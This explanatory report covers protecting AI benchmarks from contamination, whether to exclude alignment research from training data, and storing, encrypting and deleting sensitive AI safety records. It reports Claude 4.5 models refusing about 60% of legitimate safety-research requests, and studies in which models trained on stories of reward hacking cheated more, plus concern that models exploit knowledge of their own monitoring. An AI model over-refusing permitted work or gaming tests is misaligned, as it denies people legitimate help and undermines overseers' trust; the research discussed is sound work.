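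Google has tried to remove the need for that promise. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes confidential tests of a Gemini Flash Lite model inside a protected area of a cloud computer. Google could not see the questions, and the testers could not see the model's weights. The pilot used Google's own cloud service, and researchers have defeated similar protection in several processors, but this method is still much better than sending the questions in plaintext.

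New test questions help for a while. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) hid parts of test questions and asked three leading models to fill them in. The models succeeded much less often on newly generated questions than on existing ones, which suggests they had memorised less of the new material. But a new question can repeat an old one, and *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) warns that even a recently published test set may contain material that models have trained on.

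New tests can also become contaminated quickly. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 99.8% on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American school mathematics competition, and Anthropic suspects that contamination inflated the result. Students sat the exam in February 2025, and the model's public training data runs to May, so three months online may have been enough for the answers to enter that data.

Once a question is exposed, the owner should stop counting it in scores. Retired questions are still useful for practice and for measuring memorisation. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) instead proposes releasing tests in a form that people can use to evaluate models but that models cannot learn from. That would make retirement much less urgent, but an owner planning a test now can't rely on it.

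### Whether to keep alignment writing out too

Besides test questions, some researchers want to withhold alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems act as their developers intend and how to notice when they don't. *The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset* proposes excluding documents from which a model could learn about its own internal workings or about methods for detecting misbehaviour. The least selective version would drop the main alignment forums and machine learning papers entirely. The argument is that a model can't exploit information it doesn't have about its tests, and that it would lose almost no general ability.

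Models may also imitate the AI systems they read about. In January 2025, Nathan Hu and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on invented documents that described Claude as prone to reward hacking, or cheating to get a high score. The models cheated more after this training, even though the documents contained no examples of cheating to copy.

In a larger experiment, reported in *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, changing only the text about AI. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. For two more, the researchers added invented documents, about 1% of the total, about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. The researchers asked each model to choose between a good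 and a bad action in thousands of scenarios, divided into two groups. The invented documents covered only the first group.

| Training text | Bad choices, scenarios the documents covered | Bad choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Text about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Text about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

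Removing text about AI helped, but adding good examples helped far more. Doing both worked about as well as adding the examples alone. The benefit remained after post-training, the later stage that turns a base model into an assistant. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. The model trained with good examples scored two to four points lower on general ability tests.

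The harm from bad examples was less consistent. After post-training, the model trained on extra stories of misbehaviour did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier to train away. In other runs, they added the bad examples only late in training, and the harm lasted.

These were small models answering two-option questions, and picking the good option is much easier than behaving well during a long task. Anthropic has found that training on documents about Claude's constitution (its statement of how Claude should behave) and on stories about admirable AI systems also reduces misbehaviour when Claude acts as an agent. But *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), which tested adding such documents late in a model's initial training, found that the benefits spread unevenly to behaviour the researchers could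 not demonstrate, and that a small amount of conflicting data later in training could override them. That study used one simple setting and few training runs, so the question is still open.

AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that post-training usually outweighs background text. It notes that in reward-hacking experiments, cheating fell sharply after every kind of post-training that addressed behaviour. The group also describes anything it writes as "a drop in the ocean" compared with the thousands of existing stories about AI. It has a stake in the answer because it publishes AI scenarios, including one that Tice and colleagues used as material for their questions. Its point is convincing for a single essay but weaker for a whole body of writing, since removing most text about AI did change the models in Tice's experiment.

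### What exclusion would cost

If researchers put their work behind logins to keep it from crawlers, fewer people can find the mistakes in it. Researchers might also soften their criticism of AI systems for fear of what a future model will learn. A canary string avoids most of this harm because people can still read the page, but it only works if developers exclude pages that contain it from their training data.

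Models that know little about alignment would also make worse research assistants. Claude's 4.5 models refused about 60% of a set of reasonable requests for help with safety research, and Opus 4.6 refused 14%. Anthropic found that the models were mistaking legitimate work for misuse. A model trained without any safety research would probably make this mistake even more often. It would also give poor answers to a legislator who asked about the risks of AI.

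Removal would also be incomplete. In December 2024 researchers published a paper on experiments in which they told a model that a fictional company, Jones Foods, wanted it to dismiss concerns about animal welfare. An early version of Claude Opus 4 later behaved at times as if it had received the same instructions. Anthropic believes this version had been trained on transcripts released with the paper. The transcripts didn't mention the paper, so a search for its title would have missed them. Claude Opus 4.6 rarely brings up the scenario, but tools that translate its internal activity into words indicate that the model still recognises it.

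Even if filtering removed every explicit mention of a fact, models could still piece it together from scattered hints, as the experiment with the disguised city of Paris showed. A capable model could also work out from general knowledge that its developers test and monitor it. Filtering training data also doesn't affect the pages that an agent reads while it works.

The evidence supports excluding a narrow set of material: test questions, answer keys, transcripts of experiments and details of particular monitoring systems. Tice and colleagues think filtering may also be worthwhile for detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning. General arguments about how AI could go wrong should stay in, because removing them would have greater downsides and adding good examples seems to work better.

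### A 500-question test that has to last three years

Suppose a group of hospitals writes 500 questions to test whether AI models give safe advice about medicines, and plans to use them from January 2027 to December 2029. If the group publishes them all with a canary string, an AI agent could look up the answers the same day, and new models might learn them within months. Encrypting the file and publishing the password would only slow this down.

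The hospitals should publish 20 questions as samples, with a canary string, and never count them towards a score. They can divide the other 480 at random into three sets of 160, one for each year. The sets for 2028 and 2029 stay offline, encrypted under random keys rather than passwords, until the hospitals need them. The table gives the chance that the questions in use in 2029 are still secret at the end of that year, assuming only a set in use can leak.

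| Yearly chance that a set in use leaks | One set of 480 used for three years | A new set of 160 each year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73% | 90% |
| 30% | 34% | 70% |

Smaller question sets give less precise scores. For a model that gets 80% right, the margin of error is about 3.6 percentage points with 480 questions and 6.2 with 160. That is precise enough to show whether a model is broadly safe, but the hospitals would have to write more questions to distinguish two models that differ by three points.

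People writing a test should create new questions instead of adapting old exams, whose answers are all over the web. They should also avoid pasting drafts into chatbots that may train on conversations. Anthropic, for example, trains on chats from users who have agreed to it.

The hospitals can run downloadable models on their own machines. For other models, they should ask for a double-blind test or, failing that, a contract that forbids the developer from keeping the questions. If they get neither, they should assume that the developer has seen the questions and test its later models only on the next set. They should also turn off web access, because an agent's search queries could reveal the questions.

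Each January, the hospitals can run the old and new sets on the same model. Because they divided the questions at random, the two sets should be about equally hard. If the model scores more than about nine points higher on the old set, that set has probably leaked. If the hospitals learn of a leak mid-year, they should retire the set at once and open the next one early. They would then need to write replacements to have enough sets to last through the end of 2029.

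The hospitals can publish a commitment to each set at the start, using a hash and a secret random value, to show that they haven't changed the questions to favour a particular model. After the January comparison, they publish the old set and its random value so that critics can check the commitment and look for bad questions. The last set comes out in January 2030, and any further testing will need new questions.

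## Storing, moving and deleting sensitive AI safety records

An owner can publish test questions after retiring them, but many other records from AI safety work would still do harm if disclosed decades later. A laboratory, outside evaluator or research group may hold model weights, findings about dangerous capabilities, incident reports, the names of whistleblowers, interviews, and users' conversations with a model. It should first list what it holds, where every copy is, and how long each record would remain harmful if disclosed.

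| Record | Years of secrecy | Protection | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 1 to 5, or longer if they retain personal data | Encrypted in storage, and decrypted on as few machines as possible | Delete, or keep one offline copy for research |
| Hazardous test findings | Until others can find them, often months to years | Few readers, and no copies in chatbots or shared folders | Publish, or review again each year |
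| Incident reports | Months for a flaw, decades for names | Names in a separate file | Keep the report and delete the names |
| Whistleblowers' identities | 50 to 80 | Offline, away from what the person reported | Delete once no case needs them |
| Interviews | 50 to 80 | Encrypted offline, each under its own key | Delete, or move to a sealed archive |
| Users' conversations | Up to the user's lifetime | Account details removed, and few people able to search | Delete within weeks unless an incident makes them evidence |

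The figures for weights and whistleblowers follow the earlier table of secret lifetimes, and the rest are rough judgements.

### Keeping less

Evaluators can limit what could be stolen by storing only the data they need. For example, one who wants to know how often users ask a model about dangerous chemicals can store a daily count instead of the conversations.

When an organisation needs to record what people said, it should give each person a random code and keep the list matching codes to names on a different system with different administrators. A hash of the person's email address is not a safe code, because anyone with a staff directory can hash the listed addresses and look for a match. Keeping the names separate protects against someone who steals only one of the two files, but an AI agent can often still identify speakers from what they describe.

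Email, shared folders and backups all create extra copies of a record. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of leaking each year, independently of the others. If an organisation keeps 12 copies for ten years, the chance of at least one leak is 70%. With three copies it is 26%, but keeping those three for 60 years raises it to 84%. A deletion date therefore matters as much as a limit on copies. The organisation should set the date when it creates the record and make a named person responsible for meeting it.

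### Migrating in the right order

Long-lived records also need encryption that will last, which for most organisations means replacing RSA and elliptic curves. Vought (2026), in *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, told US government agencies to begin with an inventory of the encryption they use. For each system, a laboratory can record what data passes through it, how long that data must stay secret, which key exchange and signatures it uses, and who can change them. Network scanners can detect the encryption methods in use, and other programs can search code for encryption functions. The laboratory also has to ask its staff, because neither tool will find a contractor's transcription service or an old laptop in storage.

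Suppliers often don't say what encryption their products contain. The White House's 2026 executive order *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* calls for public guidance by March 2027 on what a "cryptographic bill of materials" must list. Until then, a laboratory can follow Vought's advice to treat any public-key algorithm as vulnerable unless it is known to resist quantum computers.

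Systems carrying data that will stay sensitive longest should be migrated first. Vought's memo gives priority to systems whose data will still be sensitive in 2030. If a laboratory migrates ten systems at one a month and leaves its interview server until last, an attacker can record nine more months of uploads than if the laboratory had migrated that server first.

Within each system, a laboratory should upgrade key exchange before signatures, because recordings made now threaten only key exchange. New hardware is an exception. The NSA advises buyers to prioritize quantum-resistant firmware signatures, which may be impossible to change after purchase. A laboratory that orders servers in 2027 should ask about these signatures before it pays, even if it replaces its website's certificates later.

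Administrators also have to switch off the old methods. Otherwise a visitor with outdated software will still connect using an elliptic curve alone, and an attacker may be able to steer two machines towards the weakest method both accept.

Parts of this work take an afternoon, while others take years. R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026) points out that an operator can change TLS settings immediately but can't issue new certificates until it has set up the authority that signs them. It warns that trying to "immediately finish" the work, rather than "immediately begin" it, would cause outages. Soghoian similarly fears a repeat of the Year 2000 software upgrades without the years of planning and testing. An outage can also expose records if staff who can't reach the secure system send files by ordinary email instead.

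For a few large transfers, such as moving weights between two sites, a laboratory can avoid public-key methods by carrying an AES-256 key by hand. Vought tells agencies to avoid protocols based on symmetric keys but doesn't explain why. The likely reason is that shared keys are hard to manage across a whole department, which is not much of a problem for two sites. Symmetric methods themselves remain approved if they have at least 128 bits of security against ordinary computers, according to slides by Regenscheid (2026) of NIST.

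### The official deadlines

Most official deadlines bind governments and their suppliers, not private laboratories. The White House order covers only the most important federal systems, and Vought gives the rest until 2035, so Otto's summary that the order moved the federal deadline from 2035 to 2030 is too broad. EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026) reports the dates in NIST's final transition plan, which NIST (2026) also offers as a guide to organisations outside government. Under that plan, RSA and elliptic curves become "deprecated" after 2030, meaning users may keep them if they accept the risk, and "disallowed" after 2035.

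US national security systems follow CNSA 2.0, the NSA's list of approved algorithms. Mondaq's *Migrating from Traditional Algorithms to Post-Quantum Cryptography* gives their migration dates. Britain set its migration timetable in 2025. The EU's dates are recommendations to member states, and GSMA's *Post Quantum Government Initiatives by Country and Region* lists the states' coordinated roadmap as due by 2026.

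| Source of the deadline | Whom it covers | Dates | Effect of the December 2026 warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | Users of its standards | Old methods deprecated after 2030 and disallowed after 2035 | Earlier dates promised but not yet published |
| White House and Vought | US federal agencies | Most important systems: key exchange by the end of 2030, signatures by the end of 2031. Others: 2035 | No new date |
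| CNSA 2.0 | US national security systems | New purchases from 1 January 2027, all systems by 2035 | No new date |
| NCSC | British organisations | Inventory and plan by 2028, top priorities by 2031, everything by 2035 | No new date |
| EU roadmap | Member states | Start by the end of 2026, high-risk uses by the end of 2030, most others by 2035 | No announced change |

By 6 December, the warnings had made agencies' tone more urgent but had not changed any published deadline. NIST has promised a more aggressive timetable, while the NCSC called for urgent action in line with its existing dates. Matishak and Martin (2026) note in *Feds* that the NSA's guidance also keeps the same lattice-based standards as replacements.

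The White House order may also affect AI companies directly. It gives officials until 19 December 2026 to propose a rule requiring certain government contractors to comply with NIST's standards, including the post-quantum ones, by the end of 2030. A laboratory that sells models to the US government can expect its customers to ask about compliance. It may also have trouble finding suitable products, because R Street Institute counts only 16 post-quantum implementations with the relevant government certification as of September.

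These dates are far too late for long-lived records. A British research group could upload an interview over an elliptic-curve connection in 2034 and still meet the 2035 deadline, though the speaker might need protection until 2090. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027, and to move their critical systems earlier. An organisation that holds whistleblowers' names should switch the systems that carry them to post-quantum key exchange before it accepts another report.

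### Old copies and destroyed keys

Re-encrypting an archive doesn't protect copies that someone has already taken, and a hurried migration can leave even the new copy exposed. Suppose a laboratory encrypted an incident file with AES, then encrypted the AES key with an RSA public key. Many storage systems let an administrator replace the RSA encryption on the key without re-encrypting the file, which is much faster. The AES key stays the same, so an attacker who copied only the RSA-encrypted key in 2026 can recover the AES key later and use it to decrypt a file stolen in 2030. The laboratory should therefore generate new AES keys and re-encrypt the files with them. It should then destroy the old backups, because a thief could take those instead.

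Backups make deletion difficult too, because removing one person's interview from years of backup tapes may mean rewriting every tape. If each interview is encrypted with its own random 32-byte key, the organisation can destroy that key instead, which is easier and makes every encrypted copy unreadable at once.

Destroying the key keeps the interview unreadable only as long as nobody can break AES, because the ciphertext still exists. The method also fails if a copy of the key survives in a backup of the key store, or if someone recorded the RSA-encrypted key and later breaks RSA. An organisation that destroys a key should delete the ciphertext wherever it can and list the copies it can't reach as "unreadable under AES-256", not as deleted. If AES ever weakens, the organisation can use the list to find whose records are at risk.

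Secret sharing can make deletion more final. If a file is split into three shares and any two can rebuild it, destroying two makes the file unrecoverable even with unlimited computation, as long as nobody has copied the destroyed shares.

### Records in other people's hands

An organisation can't destroy copies that someone else holds. A transcription service may keep the audio, a chatbot provider may keep the text that staff paste in, and an email company may keep backups. Before sending anything, the organisation should find out how long the provider keeps data, who can read it, and whether the provider trains models on it.

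A provider may also have to break its usual deletion schedule. OpenAI normally erased deleted ChatGPT conversations within 30 days. In May 2025, a US court hearing The New York Times's copyright case against the company ordered it to keep them. The duty to save new conversations ended that September, but OpenAI still had to keep much of what it had already saved. The order did not affect businesses whose contracts barred OpenAI from storing their data.

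A legal hold is an order or duty to preserve records, and it can also apply to the laboratory's own files. Once an organisation expects a lawsuit or an investigation, destroying relevant records can be a crime. It can still limit exposure by moving those records to a separate encrypted store and continuing to delete everything else on schedule.

Courts can also override a promise of confidentiality. From 2001, researchers working for Boston College interviewed former members of Northern Irish paramilitary groups and promised to keep the interviews secret until the speakers died. In 2011, American prosecutors demanded some of the recordings on behalf of the British authorities, and the courts made the college hand over several. Encrypting the recordings would not have protected them, because the college could open its own files.

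Stored records can also change owners. Character.AI, whose users have long, often intimate conversations with invented characters, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026) reported objections to selling these conversations. In early December, the company announced that a bidder had won its platform at auction for over $32 million, subject to court approval. It said user data would move with the service, except for the accounts and data of people under 18.

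If the court approves the sale, adult users' conversations will pass to an owner they did not choose. The treatment of minors' data suggests that a seller can leave sensitive records out of a sale if it can identify them. This is easier to arrange early. A bankrupt company can't freely destroy records that its creditors might sell, so a laboratory should delete what it doesn't need while it is solvent. It can also give an independent trustee part of the key to its most sensitive records, so that a buyer who gets the servers can't open those records alone.

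### What deletion costs

Deletion can also protect an organisation from people with good reason to investigate it. In 2005 the CIA destroyed 92 videotapes of interrogations, and Senate investigators later had to work from written accounts. An AI company could delete its test logs each month and say it was protecting privacy, and nobody could then check whether it had ignored a warning.

Old records sometimes prove useful only decades later. In 2018 Thibault Le Texier used archived recordings and notes from the 1971 Stanford Prison Experiment to show that the experimenters had told the guards how to treat the prisoners. Psychology courses had taught for decades that the guards became cruel without being told to. AI safety experiments may contain similar mistakes, and later researchers can't find them if only a summary was kept.

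Whistleblowers may need the records too. An employee who loses a job after reporting a danger has to prove that the report came first. The organisation can give the employee a signed and dated receipt containing a cryptographic commitment to the report. The employee can then prove when they made the report, even if the organisation has deleted their name from its records.

The best general rule is to keep evidence of the organisation's actions for a long time, but to delete the identities of people who merely appear in it much sooner. The rule doesn't settle cases where a person's identity is itself evidence, such as an inquiry into which manager dismissed a warning. For those records, the organisation can choose an option between open storage and deletion.

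One option is to split the key among the laboratory, an outside trustee and a university archive, so that any two can open the records. The laboratory can't read them secretly, and the other two can open them if it refuses to cooperate with an inquiry. Two custodians might still collude, or a court might order two of them to comply. Putting the custodians in different countries makes both harder but would also slow a legitimate investigation.

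A controlled archive suits research better, with supervised access like that which OpenSAFELY gives to health records. The archive should publish a catalogue listing the type and date of each sealed record and the rules for opening it, because investigators can't ask for records they don't know exist. A log of the date of each deletion, the kind of record and who approved it lets an auditor notice if the laboratory destroyed an unusual number of files just after an incident.

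### Two hundred interviews

Suppose a research group interviews 200 employees of AI laboratories between January and June 2027 about how their employers handle safety. Some will describe breaches of company policy. The youngest interviewee is 25 and could face harm for life if the interviews leaked, so the group decides to keep them secret for 60 years, until 2087.

The interview project collects job titles and start dates only when it needs them. It holds 170 interviews in person and 30 by video, and the video interviews use a service whose key exchange combines an elliptic curve with ML-KEM. A speech model on an offline laptop transcribes the recordings, so no transcription company receives the audio.

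Each interviewee gets a random code, and the list linking codes to names is kept on paper in a safe at a different address from the transcripts. The group still treats every transcript as identifying information, because in the earlier test on Anthropic's published interviews, an AI agent apparently identified nine of 33 scientists. At that rate, it would identify about 55 of the 200 interviewees.

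The group also has to show that it didn't invent its evidence. An outside auditor listens to 20 recordings picked at random and compares them with the transcripts. If 20 of the 200 interviews were fake, the sample would have an 89% chance of including at least one. The group then destroys the recordings, because a voice can identify a speaker, and publishes a commitment to each transcript so that nobody can alter the transcripts later.

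An hour's interview comes to about 9,000 words, so all the transcripts together take up only about 11 megabytes. That is small enough for the group to use secret sharing, splitting each transcript into three shares, any two of which are enough to rebuild it. The group keeps one set and sends the others by courier to a law firm and a university archive. Each custodian encrypts its set, and they refresh the shares every two years. The group analyses the transcripts on two offline laptops and destroys their drives when it publishes its report in June 2028.

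| Record | When it goes | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings | After the audit, by August 2027 | Voices identify people |
| Working copies | June 2028 | The analysis is finished |
| List of names | December 2028 | Interviewees have had six months to raise problems with the report |
| Transcripts of people who chose deletion | 2032 | Critics have had four years to question the findings |
| Other transcripts | Sealed until 2087 | Inquiries and later research may need them |

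Suppose 60 people choose deletion in 2032 and the other 140 agree to the sealed archive. At least two of the three custodians, and preferably all three, must destroy their shares of those 60 transcripts. Interviewees keep their own codes, so anyone who changes their mind can still ask for deletion after the list of names is gone.

The consent form should explain that a judge could order two custodians to rebuild a transcript, and that a legal hold imposed before December 2028 would stop the group from destroying the list of names.

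The group checks its encryption inventory every January and whenever there is serious cryptographic news. Such news is likely, because the Cryptography Incident Review Group expects improvements to the new lattice attack. An unconfirmed paper justifies pausing sensitive uploads for a few weeks, which causes little disruption, but not replacing a working system. Experts found the error in Yilei Chen's lattice algorithm, for example, in eight days.

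Suppose that in 2029 someone breaks ML-KEM, and the elliptic curve has already been broken. The group can see from its inventory that the stored shares are unaffected, since couriers carried them, but that anyone who recorded the encrypted traffic from the 30 video calls may be able to watch them. The group can't write to those 30 people because it has destroyed the list of names. It can publish a notice that interviews held by video in early 2027 may no longer be secret, and the interviewees will know that it applies to them.
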